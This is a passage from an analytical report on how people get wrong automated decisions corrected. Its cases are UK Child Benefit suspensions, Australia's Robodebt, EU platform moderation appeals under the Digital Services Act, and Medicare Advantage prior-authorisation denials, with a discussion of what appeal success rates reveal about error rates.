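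The number of calls is a similarly limited measure. HMRC handled over 22,500 between August 2025 and February 2026, nearly one for every suspended claim, but that total doesn't show how many people had to call more than once, and it excludes anyone who gave up in the queue. HMRC tracked no other indicator of service quality, such as a one-question survey rating of burden.

HMRC pointed out to the auditors that complaints and compensation had stayed low. But the complaint figures covered all its Child Benefit compliance work, not just the suspensions. It had paid compensation to 51 people, 0.4% of those whose benefit it had wrongly suspended, and the payments totalled £3,200, or about £63 each. To get the money, people had to show loss or distress, which meant starting another claim with the office that had just stopped their benefit. Many who had suffered a loss may have chosen not to claim.

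HMRC had predicted in its equality assessment that eligible people would face a "small additional administrational burden", and it preferred this to asking every family to reconfirm its claim from time to time. Its choice probably did take claimants fewer hours in total. If reconfirming took 6.9 million families five minutes each, they would spend 575,000 hours on it. Even if all 14,156 wrongly suspended claimants had needed ten hours each, the total would have been about 142,000. But comparing total hours leaves out the large difference between spending five minutes while still receiving the benefit and spending ten hours without it.

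The second rollout, which began in March 2026, removed much of the burden. Claimants now have at least a month to respond before HMRC suspends their benefit. HMRC again checks payroll records first, and its travel data includes ferries and trains. The first letter asks only for tickets and bank statements, which claimants have been able to send online since April. HMRC opened only 50 cases a week at first and phoned claimants to check whether they understood the forms. Self-employed parents do not appear in the payroll records, so they are still more likely to have to prove where they live.

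### Robodebt and the five-year-old payslip

HMRC changed its process within four weeks of problems emerging, while Australia's Department of Human Services kept using a harsher one for about four years. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, examined what went wrong, and Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints its overview of the scheme.

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. The tax office's records showed only what an employer had paid over a longer period, often a whole year. Robodebt's software divided that sum evenly among the fortnights and treated the result as the person's income. Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half, when she had no income. She reported all this correctly. The software would spread her A$13,000 over 26 fortnights,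 treat her as earning A$500 in each, and record an overpayment for every fortnight on benefits in which A$500 was above the income limit.

The department had compared its files with tax data for years, but a mismatch had only prompted an officer to review the file. Officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, contacted the person and, if necessary, required the employer to provide exact pay details. Robodebt was to cover 866,857 possible overpayments from the first three financial years alone, and it transferred the officer's work to the recipient. It also automated much more than HMRC's data match did. If the recipient did not supply acceptable details, the system raised the debt, usually with no officer involved, and added a 10% penalty. Officials had designed it this way to save money, and a minister had agreed to its development, although government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging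 might not be lawful.

Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, people needed payslips from as long as five years earlier to contradict the department's averaged income figure, but its website had told them to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had gone out of business or would not help, and some people were too embarrassed to tell a former boss that they had been on benefits. Officials left the compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the scheme was supposed to exclude or assist some vulnerable people, but the markers on their files often lapsed.

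As in the UK, failing to respond counted against people. In trials in 2015, only about 40% of the people contacted responded, so the department could have foreseen that most debts would be based on averages. By late January 2017, the online system had raised debts based on averages against 99,404 people, 76% of those it had processed. Some had moved house and never received the letter. Others had logged in and confirmed the yearly total because it was correct, without being warned that the system would then average it.

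### Hundreds of rulings against one method

Recipients could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that reconsiders government decisions. The debt notices did not explain the calculation, so recipients first had to work out what they were appealing against. This route is still slow. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) gives a median of 16 weeks for tribunal cases involving Services Australia, the department's successor.

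People who reached the tribunal often won. Kyrou (2024), in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, counts 431 decisions between 2016 and 2022 in which the tribunal was not satisfied with a debt because the debt relied on averaging. The tribunal accepted averaging in about 114 others, but the Royal Commission found that those decisions had not considered the relevant law (*Like reading your own obituary*, The Canberra Times). Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled in March 2017 that an average could not prove a debt, and he reached the same conclusion in four more cases that year.

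The department complied with each ruling only for the person who brought the case. It found other evidence or recalculated the debt as the tribunal directed, and went on averaging everyone else's income. It could do this quietly because the tribunal did not publish decisions at this first level, which also meant that later claimants could not cite them. An appeal would probably have produced a public ruling, but the department never appealed. Kyrou reports an internal recommendation from May 2018 not to challenge one decision because doing so would put averaging "squarely into the public arena".

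*Official never read key robodebt ruling* (The New Daily, 2023) reports that the manager of the department's appeals branch told the inquiry she had not read a key ruling. She said her branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. That may be true, but the branch could have seen that the tribunal kept rejecting the same calculation just by keeping a running count of the reasons the department lost.

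In 2019, a woman named Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court. Government lawyers advised that averaging her income could not establish what she owed. The department could defend the method and get a ruling on it, or recalculate her debt from other evidence, arrive at zero and hope the case would end. It chose to recalculate, partly to avoid correcting the system. That November, in a second case, Amato, the court declared that averaged income could not by itself prove a debt, and the government stopped relying on it.

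Reversing a wrong decision does not necessarily correct the system that made it. In hundreds of these cases, the person appealed, the tribunal found the calculation inadequate, and the department dealt with the debt. Ordinary appeal statistics would make this look like a working remedy, but the appeals did almost nothing to reduce the work for people who came later. After HMRC's payroll check, by contrast, complaints from some parents led to reinstatement for thousands who may never have complained. A record of the burden would need to capture this difference, for instance by noting whether an operator that lost an appeal then searched for other cases with the same fault.

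Australia has since changed its rules, and a new tribunal opened in October 2024. It must publish decisions that involve significant conclusions of law, and it can compel an agency to attend a hearing. Its president must report systemic problems to ministers. Kyrou, a judge, is confident that a tribunal with these powers would have acted on Robodebt by March 2017.

There is some reason to doubt that agencies will learn from tribunal decisions. The Commonwealth Ombudsman examined four agencies and found that they sometimes left tribunal cases to fairly junior lawyers and treated each decision as relevant only to its own case. In October 2024 the Department of Social Services announced that it would review another group of debts using its own interpretation of the law, even though a tribunal decision that August had cast doubt on its method. That decision came from the old tribunal, so it doesn't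 test the new powers, but the practice seems to have continued after Robodebt.

### Paying people back

In 2020 the government agreed to refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people and to cancel debts worth A$1.751 billion in total. A class action settlement then paid roughly A$112 million in 2022. After the Royal Commission uncovered evidence that their lawyers had not seen, the claimants went back to court, and in June 2026 a judge approved a further A$475 million in compensation.

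People harmed by an earlier demand for documents had to do more paperwork to get a share of the settlement. Under the terms in the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025), they had to register by 6 March 2026 and then choose between a fixed payment and an individual assessment. The proposed fixed payment was A$750 to A$1,750 for many of those who had paid a false debt, and A$350 to A$1,000 for those who had never paid but had evidence that the debt had caused them some other loss. An individual assessment could bring up to A$50,000 for a personal injury, including psychiatric illness, but required material from a medical practitioner.

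Garbutt-Young reports in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* that about 125,000 of an estimated 450,000 affected people registered. The gap is an imperfect measure of abandonment because some of those affected were not entitled to claim and others may have decided the sum wasn't worth the trouble. Still, the government knew who most of these people were because it had sent them the notices.

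According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, fixed payments are expected between October 2026 and March 2027, and the first individually assessed payments in mid-2028. For someone who received a false debt in late 2016, the time to correction is under four years if measured to the government's decision to cancel the debt, and close to twelve if measured to full compensation. Anyone who reports such a figure has to state the end point.

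### What court records add

The United States has had many disputes of this kind, including those over Michigan's unemployment fraud system. In *How Do Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems Used in Public Benefits Determinations Fail?*, Gules-Guctas analysed 71 federal and state court dockets, the official records of filings in each case. All 71 cases challenged decisions based on algorithms in disability, unemployment or food assistance programmes.

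The study traces the errors to the point where someone turns a statute into instructions for a computer. This can go wrong because the data is flawed, the designers made a poor choice, or the system can't do what the law requires. The British and Australian cases fit this account fairly well. Travel records that omit ferries are flawed data, and averaging a year's pay when the law assesses income by the fortnight was a design choice. The account also helps explain why individual victories change so little. A father can prove that he came home from Calais, but the records used for the next check will still omit ferries. Gules-Guctas therefore argues for joint legal, organisational and technical oversight instead of fixing errors afterwards.

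Court records are a poor guide to how common each cause is, because a case enters them only if someone realised that the decision was wrong, kept going and found a legal argument. An earlier dissertation, *Naming And Blaming Automated Decision-Making Systems* (Gules-Guctas, 2023), combined interviews with court opinions, expert reports and testimony. Gules-Guctas found that claimants received no explanation they could use and that challenging an automated decision in the agencies' own hearings was futile. Redress in court depended on claimants' persistence and, critically, on whether they could argue that the agency had violated due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure. Someone with an equally wrong decision but no such argument might have had no way to get it reversed.

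Reversing a wrong benefit decision is expensive. *The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2021) describes earlier American benefit systems that cut people off without explanation and kept no audit trail showing why. Court review had limited value because people tend to defer to a computer's findings. These problems wasted hundreds of millions of dollars and led to costly litigation.

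The 2026 Robodebt settlement provided A$13.5 million for the claimants' legal costs and up to A$60 million for running the compensation scheme. The company that financed the renewed case was to ask the court for another A$71.25 million, or 15% of the compensation. Hardly anyone could pay for such a case alone over a debt of a few thousand dollars. Without a group action or a financial backer, they have to rely on the agency to recheck its own decisions.

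## How do appeals against automated moderation turn out?

Users of large online platforms in the European Union can contest a moderation decision without a lawyer or a financial backer. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024, they can complain to the platform for free and then take the dispute to an outside body, usually also for free. Platforms have to publish the results, so figures exist for tens of millions of appeals.

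Software makes many of the original moderation decisions. TikTok removed about 112 million items in the second half of 2025, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*, and automated systems acted on 93.8% of the violating content before any person reviewed it. For the first half of 2026, Social Media Today reports about 104 million removals, 94.1% of them automated. Staff still write the rules and are supposed to supervise the handling of complaints.

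### From a removed post to a court

Suppose a platform's software mistakes a museum's photo of a marble statue for pornography and takes it down. The European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* explains that the platform must send the museum a statement of reasons naming the law or rule the photo supposedly broke. If the reason is vague, the museum has little to argue against. In a complaint about YouTube, the German civil liberties group GFF argues that the grounds for a suspension often remain unclear, and that users who ask for more detail often get no fuller explanation or wait a long time for one.

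The museum can next file an internal complaint with the platform. Article 20 of the Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires the platform to reverse its decision without undue delay if the complaint shows that the photo broke no law or rule. The platform must also explain its answer and tell the museum about other ways to challenge the decision. It cannot leave these answers to software alone. Qualified staff must supervise them, though a supervisor may never read a particular complaint.

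The museum can also go to an out-of-court dispute body, which a national regulator has certified as independent and expert. There are nine such bodies, according to *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* by Eder, Russo and colleagues, and the platform pays for the procedure. Under Article 21, in the text Prighter reproduces, the museum can choose any certified body without first complaining to the platform. The platform has to engage with the body in good faith but doesn't have to follow its decision, and only a court can order it to put the photo back.

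Platforms must tell users about the dispute bodies, but Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* describes little progress. The Appeals Centre is one of these bodies and covers Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube. TikTok told it and other bodies in August 2025 that improvements should come by the end of the year, then did not answer a follow-up in December. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, may have a more basic problem. According to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*, the European Commission, which enforces the Act against the largest platforms, reached a preliminary view that Meta had not given users a lawful way to challenge moderation decisions.

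### Accuracy and correction in one report

Since July 2025, platforms have had to record their figures in a common format, which the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) sets out as a spreadsheet. In the part on complaints, a platform enters how many it received, how many of its decisions it upheld, partly reversed or fully reversed, and the median number of hours it took to decide. It gives these figures for each kind of decision, such as removing a post, closing an account or declining to act on a user's report.

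In the next part, on automation, the platform enters how many measures software took alone, along with the software's accuracy, precision and recall. Precision here is the share of the software's removals that were right, so a precision of 97% means 3% of removals were wrong. Recall is the share of rule-breaking content that the software caught. Accuracy normally means the share of all its decisions that were right, including decisions to leave content up. The very largest platforms also have to break these figures down by official EU language.

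Correction time and error rate already appear in the same legal report, for the same service and period. This is close to the proposal to count the burden of correction, and it applies to some of the largest automated decision systems in the world.

However, the form splits complaint outcomes by the kind of decision but not by whether software or a person made it, so a reader can't work out how often users get automated removals overturned. A platform could easily add this breakdown if its records already show which removals were automatic.

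The median time also covers only the period from when the user sends a complaint to when the platform answers. It leaves out the days before the user noticed the removal, the time spent finding the right form, and any delay in restoring the post afterwards. It doesn't show how many times the user had to complain.

A platform can even lower its median time by rejecting complaints quickly. For example, software might reject 60% of complaints within a minute, while staff spend three weeks on the other 40% and reverse many of those decisions. The median would be under a minute, although everyone who got a decision corrected had waited three weeks. The form doesn't include separate medians for successful and unsuccessful complaints. The median for successful complaints would be much closer to the time to correction.

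### What the complaint figures show

The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users contested 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems, and that the platforms reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million. In the first half of 2025, 99% of moderation decisions enforced the platforms' own terms and conditions, so most of these disputes are probably about company rules rather than the law.

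Kieran Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* adds up the largest platforms' reports for the second half of 2025, the first period reported in a common format. In Maynard's unofficial count, platforms fully or partly reversed 39.1% of the decisions for which they gave an outcome (17.7 million of 45.3 million). The rate varied widely between services.

| Service | Complaints, July–December 2025 | Decisions reversed, fully or partly |
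|---|---|---|
| Google Search | 17.8 million | No outcomes given |
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46.2% |
| YouTube | 7.0 million | 9.6% |
| Google Shopping | 2.3 million | 90.3% |
| SHEIN | 0.5 million | 93.5% |
| Amazon | 0.4 million | 67.1% |
| Snapchat | 0.1 million | 11.8% |

The increase in the reversal rate from 30% to 39.1% doesn't show that moderation got worse. The first figure covers two years, and the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) explains that platforms used different labels and categories before the common format. Maynard calls the reversal rate the closest thing the Act provides to a self-graded error rate. But users choose which decisions to contest, so the rate for those decisions may be very different from the rate for all decisions.

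Differences in reversal rates between services also don't show which one makes the most mistakes. A shop may lose a listing because it left out a safety certificate, then supply the certificate and ask for a review. If the marketplace records this as a complaint and a reversal, its original decision may still have been right. This could explain some of the very high rates for shopping services, which Maynard thinks reflect disputed listings that marketplaces restore after review. YouTube's low rate could come from more accurate decisions or from reviewers who seldom overturn them.

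Services also differ in what they count as a complaint. *Report Appeals*, published by Automattic, the company behind Tumblr and WordPress.com, lists 161 appeals from people unhappy with how the company had handled a report. Automattic rejected two, approved none and classed the other 159 as invalid. A service that counted invalid appeals as decisions "upheld" would seem to have reviewed 161 decisions and found them all correct.

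The platforms' accuracy figures are also hard to compare with their complaint figures. TikTok reported that 97.6% of its automated enforcement decisions in the second half of 2025 were "confirmed as correct", according to Social Media Today. If software made 93.8% of the 112 million removals, about 2.5 million automated removals were not confirmed. But 46.2% of the 15.4 million complaints led to reversals, which is about 7.1 million, nearly three times as many.

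Both TikTok figures could be accurate. Complaints also cover suspended accounts, posts that TikTok made harder to find and reports that it declined to act on, which a count of removals may leave out. TikTok may also check its accuracy by a stricter standard than it uses for complaints. The published totals don't show how much of the gap each explains. But a reader who saw only the 97.6% would not know that TikTok had changed 7 million decisions after users objected.

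Meta has published two error rates that are not directly comparable. SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026) quotes an executive who wrote that one or two in every ten of Meta's removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes. More recent Meta reports put wrong removals at less than 0.1% of the content that users produce. The rates cover different dates, and the first is a share of removals while the second is a share of everything users post, most of which breaks no rule.

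### Winning because the platform sent nothing

Very few users go on to a dispute body. Maynard counts 14,989 out-of-court disputes in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 internal complaints with a known outcome. Dispute bodies decided 7,770 cases and ruled against the platform in 85.5% of them. The European Commission says that in the first half of the year, they reviewed over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned the platforms' decisions in 52% of closed cases.

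Independent reviewers often decide against platforms without seeing the disputed post, so these decisions don't show that the reviewers thought the platform was wrong. The Appeals Centre asks the platform for the content and may decide for the user by default if nothing arrives within 30 days. In the year to March 2026, it made 10,285 decisions, of which 7,378 (72%) were defaults. In the cases where it saw the content, it overturned 1,714 platform decisions and upheld 1,193.

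The platform thus lost 59% of the cases that the Appeals Centre could review and 88% of all the cases the Centre decided. The 85.5% in Maynard's count is much closer to 88%, which suggests that it too includes many defaults. Defaults would also help explain the increase since the first half of 2025, because the Centre began accepting disputes about suspended accounts in June of that year, and platforms seldom send it anything to review in those cases.

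User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, had similar results. Eder and colleagues report that it found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded cases, but in 72.1% of those that received a substantive legal review. Where a platform had restricted content and should have sent it for review, User Rights made 66% of its decisions without the necessary information, and nearly all of those were in the user's favor. Several of the article's contributors work for User Rights and the others for a company that sells moderation software and advice, so they have an interest in platforms taking the system seriously.

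A default rule is still sensible, because without one a platform could win any dispute by refusing to send the post. Under the rule, silence counts against the platform, which usually has the evidence. HMRC did the opposite with Child Benefit when it ended payments to parents who did not reply. A default shows that the platform failed to justify its decision, but it is not evidence that the decision was wrong.

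Platforms have given reasons for sending nothing. In October 2025 YouTube said that the Appeals Centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed to share users' data, according to The Sun (Malaysia)'s *YouTube criticised for poor cooperation in EU content dispute cases*. The two have since agreed on terms, and YouTube has sent its first items. Eder and colleagues add that some platforms have trouble tracing a moderation decision through their own systems. An Austrian dispute body said that platforms' complicated registration process had hindered cooperation in about 44% of its admissible cases. Users can't fix these problems and have to wait while the platform and the dispute body resolve them.

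Over 2,100 of the 2,907 reviewed cases behind the 59% figure involved posts that a platform had left up after someone reported them, rather than content that users had lost. The Appeals Centre sided with the person who wanted the post removed in 63% of these cases. It can often review such posts through a link because they are still online. Three organisations concerned with hate speech brought over 1,000 of these cases, so the overall rate depends a good deal on who has learned to use the service.

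The Appeals Centre made nearly 1,800 decisions about removed content and saw the post in just under 600 cases. It disagreed with the platform in 52% of those cases. The rate was 65% for posts removed under rules on restricted goods and 48% for posts removed as adult nudity. In one nudity case, a Czech photographer contested the removal of a picture in December 2025. The subject's nipples were already blurred, as Meta's rules require, and Meta restored the picture in March 2026.

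### Suspended accounts

A person who loses an account may also lose photos, contacts and customers. By March 2026, users had sent the Appeals Centre more than 14,000 requests about account suspensions, of which more than 5,000 were within its scope. It received the content it needed for a review in fewer than 150 of these cases. It overturned about 35% of the suspensions it could review.

The 35% figure covers under 3% of the eligible disputes, and which ones it covers depended on what the platforms sent. If they mainly sent material that clearly broke the rules, the true rate of wrong suspensions among all eligible disputes would be higher. It could also be lower if staff were less able to find the content in old or serious cases, and the sample is too small and selective to tell.

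Reviewing a suspension is difficult because it may follow several violations over months. The Appeals Centre asks only for the last item that supposedly broke the rules. Platforms sometimes reply that they can't find it, even when the user has provided all the details the platforms had agreed to search with. In other cases they send the text of the user's profile, which is little help. They also sometimes argue that a suspension for repeated violations is outside Article 21, which the Appeals Centre rejects. Meta sent the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes about Facebook and Instagram suspensions.

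Most of these users therefore receive a default decision in their favour, which can be issued without anyone examining the suspension. The platform doesn't have to follow the decision, so they may still be locked out. The Appeals Centre says that frustrated users write to it every week. To appeal, a user has to make an account on its website and fill in a form, and a decision takes an average of 65 days across all its cases.

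Many others get no decision. About half of the Appeals Centre's 24,000 disputes were ineligible, and User Rights turned away 4,281 of the 8,749 cases it received. Some people had not supplied enough information, and others had complaints that the body doesn't handle. The Appeals Centre, for example, excludes hacked accounts and child sexual abuse material. A parent wrongly banned because a family photo was flagged as abuse material would have to find another body or go to court.

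Appeal statistics usually count a case as corrected when a reviewer changes the decision, but a platform may not act on a recommendation from User Rights. User Rights tracks what happens afterwards, and Eder and colleagues report the results. TikTok ended up handling the content as User Rights had recommended close to 90% of the time, and Meta around 13%. These figures include cases where the platform had been right. Complainants got what they had asked for 69% of the time at TikTok, 53% at LinkedIn and under 7% at Meta.

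These differences are very large for companies subject to the same law. A user with the same evidence and patience would have a far better chance at TikTok than at Meta, and overturn rates alone would not show this. The Commission's reporting form has a field for the percentage of out-of-court decisions that platforms have implemented, but no equivalent for internal complaints. A platform that upholds an internal complaint presumably restores the post, but users would benefit from some confirmation of that.

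At User Rights, the platform sees the user's explanation at the start and can reverse its decision before anyone rules on the case, which spares the user most of the wait. Such reversals ended 35.8% of completed cases, though the share ranged from about 2% at one platform to more than half at another. The platform could presumably have reached the same conclusion from an internal complaint, if the user made one and somebody read it properly.

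### Two lost accounts

On 24 September 2026, Jasmine Ault of Toronto lost a 20-year-old Facebook account and two Instagram accounts. *Canadian says Meta won’t let her talk to a human* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that she could reach only Meta's AI chatbots, which did not resolve the problem. According to SmarterArticles' summary of further reporting by CBC News, Ault stayed up for about 26 hours trying to appeal. Within minutes of submitting the appeal, she learned that Meta had closed her case and would not accept another. She then paid US$14.99 for a subscription that she thought included human support, but got another chatbot, which closed her ticket because she had reached her "limit of support interactions".

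Meta has not said publicly which rule it thinks Ault broke. She suspects that someone tried to hack her account, because she found records of suspicious logins. We don't know whether the decision was wrong or whether software made it. But if it was wrong, more persistence would not have helped her, because Meta had stopped accepting appeals. Canada is outside the DSA, so she could not take the case to a European dispute body. If an EU user's complaint ended the same way within a few minutes, it would lower the platform's median time.

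The second case was certainly an error. On 28 November 2026 a software developer, Noah Dunnagan, posted on X that Google had banned his account. He had lost access to his email, his photos and Antigravity, Google's AI coding tool. According to TechRadar's *Google admits ‘false positive’ account lockouts*, Google's message said a bot might have created the account. *A Google account ban just went viral* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the post spread over the weekend and drew comments from Elon Musk and Tim Sweeney, the head of Epic Games.

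Google then called the ban "a mistake on our part" and blamed systems that look for hijacked accounts. IANS's *Account disabling was mistake, not linked to Gemini and Antigravity* (2026) reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, confirmed that automated security signals had caused the ban. Senior people at Google had noticed the error and restored the account.

Dunnagan had his account back within about two days of his post. He got this quick correction by attracting the attention of people inside the company, which most users can't do. The Canadian Press notes that Meta also restored some of the accounts in a New York Times article after the newspaper raised them. If an operator mixed such cases with ordinary appeals, its average correction time would make ordinary appeals look faster than they are. It could avoid this by recording whether each correction began with the appeal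 form, a journalist or a member of staff.

Google also said it would expand verification by text message so that more people can recover a suspended account themselves. Users who still have the phone number on file could enter a code in a minute instead of spending days on appeals. This would help much less if they have changed numbers or have to prove that a photo was innocent.

### When users complain too often

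Users who keep appealing can lose the right to complain for a time. Under Article 23 of the DSA, if someone frequently submits manifestly unfounded complaints, a platform must issue a warning and then stop processing that person's complaints for a reasonable period. The rule is meant to prevent misuse of a system that other people need, and machine-written appeals could make such misuse much easier.

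By Maynard's count, platforms imposed about 1.65 million of these suspensions in the second half of 2025, including 1,516,915 by YouTube. A suspension doesn't necessarily mean losing an account, since YouTube may ignore a user's complaints for a while but leave the account open. Over the same period, the platforms in the count imposed only 438 suspensions for unfounded reports about other people's content.

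YouTube reversed roughly 670,000 decisions in that half-year, so it imposed more than two suspensions for every successful complaint. Spam could explain both the low success rate and the large number of suspensions. A few people might send thousands of identical complaints from many accounts, and suspending them would help everyone else.

A creator who knows that a removal was wrong will probably complain again after a standard refusal. If YouTube treats the first refusal as proof that the second complaint is unfounded, it will suspend some of the people who most need a proper review. On the reporting form, platforms give the number of suspensions they imposed, but any further explanation is optional, so readers can't tell these users from spammers in the totals. YouTube could check for such mistakes by having independent reviewers look at a random sample of the complaints it cut off.

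Users whose complaints YouTube no longer processes can still turn to a dispute body or a court. Few seem to go to a dispute body. Appeals Centre Europe received 488 eligible disputes about YouTube in the twelve months to March 2026.

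## What does appeal success say about errors nobody appealed?

In American health insurance, too, most people who receive a refusal never challenge it. The fullest figures are for Medicare Advantage. These private plans cover more than half of the people on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older and disabled Americans. Nearly everyone in them needs prior authorisation for some services, usually expensive ones such as hospital stays and chemotherapy. The research organisation KFF analysed the insurers' returns to the government in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). It found that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and the insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of the appealed denials.

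The 80.7% success rate covers only the roughly 470,000 denials that someone appealed, so we can't conclude from it that about four in five of all denials were wrong. Nobody appealed the other 3.6 million, and the appeal figures are consistent with nearly all of those being right or nearly all being wrong.

### A range from 9% to 98%

Some simple algebra shows how much the figures leave open. Let *a* be the appeal rate and *r* the overturn rate. Count every overturned denial as an error and every upheld one as correct. The share of all denials that people appealed and won is then *a·r*. The share that nobody appealed is 1 − *a*, and some unknown fraction of these, *u*, were wrong. The error rate among denials, *e*, is therefore

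*e* = *a·r* + (1 − *a*)·*u*

Since *u* could be anything from 0 to 1,

*a·r* ≤ *e* ≤ *a·r* + (1 − *a*)

In 2024, *a* was 0.115 and *r* was 0.807, so *a·r* was about 0.09. The error rate among denials was between 9% and 98%, or about 380,000 to 4 million wrong denials.

The width of this range is 1 − *a*, so it depends only on the share of denials that people appeal. If 40% of the appeals had succeeded instead of 80.7%, the range would have been just as wide, running from 5% to 93%. If people had appealed half of all denials with the same 80.7% success rate, it would have run from 40% to 90%. Anyone who applies the 80.7% to every denial is assuming that *u* equals *r*, as if people chose at random which denials to appeal.

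The rarer appeals are, the less we can infer from their success rate about the error rate across all denials. Kaiser's members and their doctors appealed 1.6% of its denials and won 51% of those appeals. Its error rate could have been anything from under 1% to over 99%, because we don't know how many of the unappealed denials were wrong.

Both counting rules are also debatable. A denial that the insurer later overturned may have been reasonable given the papers it had at the time. If that happened often, even 9% is too high. The upper limit may be too low, because insurers may uphold their own mistakes. If an insurer approved 10 of 14 therapy sessions and then added two more on appeal, the published figures would count this as an overturned denial.

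### Which denials involved AI

The Medicare Advantage data don't show which denials involved AI. Insurers report totals for each of their government contracts, without breaking them down by type of service or by how they reached the decision.

Surveys of insurers suggest that they use AI much more to approve requests than to deny them. *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*, from the association of US state insurance regulators (NAIC), reports how 93 companies answered questions from 16 states. The survey covered individual, employer and student policies, but not Medicare Advantage. Of 76 companies in the individual market, 52 were using AI to review requests for approval, planning to or exploring the idea, and 29 already had it in operation. Only nine were using, planning or exploring AI for denials, and four had it in operation. Several companies added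 that their staff make every denial. According to KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review*, many insurers also pledged in 2025 to have medical professionals review denials that involve clinical questions.

Software can still affect a denial that a person makes. In 2024 the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published internal documents from three large Medicare Advantage insurers. At UnitedHealthcare, early tests of an automated authorisation model led to faster reviews and more denials. According to meeting minutes, the extra denials were due to evidence against the treatment that reviewers had previously missed, so they may have been correct. UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that nH Predict, an algorithm heavily criticised in the press, did not decide who could enter a nursing facility.

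CVS, another of the three, tested a model that automatically approved hospital and nursing admissions. The company counted an automatic approval as a "mistake" if its staff thought the request should have been denied, and calculated mistake rates of 1.5% at one setting and 2.1% at another. Across nearly half a million Medicare Advantage requests, the difference between the two settings added more than $8 million in medical costs. The rate covers a clearly stated set of decisions, but that set leaves out wrong denials, which cost the insurer nothing unless somebody appeals.

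### Why so many appeals succeed

A high overturn rate may mean that an insurer's first decisions are poor, but it can also have other causes. Figures for different kinds of care help to distinguish these causes. The HHS Office of Inspector General, the US health department's watchdog, examined requests for care after a hospital stay that 19 Medicare Advantage insurers received in June 2024. Its findings appear in *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) and a companion report. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) combines the two. The last column of the table below applies the formula to each kind of care.

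| Type of care | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appealed denials overturned | Possible error rate among denials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% to 99% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation facility | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% to 82% |
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% to 77% |

The share of all denials that insurers overturned, which is the lower end of each range, hardly differs between the three, although the nursing denials look by far the worst on overturn rates alone.

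People may mostly appeal when they have a strong case. A doctor has more reason to spend an hour contesting a denial when the request clearly met the rules. The amount of money at stake probably matters too. Medicare's average payment is about $16,000 for a stay in a skilled nursing facility, $24,000 for inpatient rehabilitation and $43,000 for a long-term care hospital, and the appeal rates rise in the same order. Hospitals and families may be willing to appeal a doubtful case when the bill is $43,000, which would lower the success rate. The pattern is consistent with this explanation, but three kinds of care are too few to establish it.

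This kind of selection can hardly explain a 95% success rate by itself, because patients and doctors would have to predict almost perfectly which denials the insurer would reverse. UnitedHealth overturned 99.7% of its appealed nursing denials, according to *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* in Becker's Payer Issues. At that rate, whether a patient gets the care after a denial depends almost entirely on whether someone appeals.

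Missing documents are another possible cause, which KFF mentions in its analysis of the 2024 figures. If a hospital forgets to send the therapist's notes, the insurer may reasonably refuse the stay, then approve it once the notes arrive with the appeal. The patient still waits, but the hospital may be at fault.

Insurers may also overturn some correct denials to avoid outside review. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. If the reviewer disagrees, the plan's government star rating suffers, which affects how it compares with its rivals. KFF points out that an insurer that expects few appeals may find it easier to reverse a denial than to let the case go further. But the same external review applies to all three kinds of care, and the insurers still upheld most of the appealed denials for rehabilitation and long-term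 hospitals. The incentive to avoid review might explain more of the difference in overturn rates if insurers give in mainly when doing so costs them little, as it does for a nursing stay.

The inspector general took the 95% as a sign that some patients were initially denied care they needed, and was concerned about the denials nobody appealed. Its report found that naviHealth, a contractor owned by UnitedHealth, handled half of all the nursing requests and denied 14% of them, compared with 11% at insurers that handled requests themselves. Insurers overturned 97% of naviHealth's appealed denials. Either poor first reviews or a policy of conceding every appeal would produce this pattern. Insurers could help distinguish between the two by recording whether each successful appeal included new information.

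Appeal figures will become even harder to interpret if insurers learn to predict appeals. In late 2022 and early 2023, UnitedHealthcare staff discussed using machine learning to flag requests that resembled earlier appealed cases, so that the company could make the right decision sooner. The Senate subcommittee suspected that the effort targeted likely appeals rather than wrong denials in general. The documents record only a discussion, not a working system. If an insurer did correct only the denials that people were likely to contest, its appeals would fall and it would seem to be making fewer mistakes, while patients too ill or too tired to appeal would receive as many wrong denials as before.

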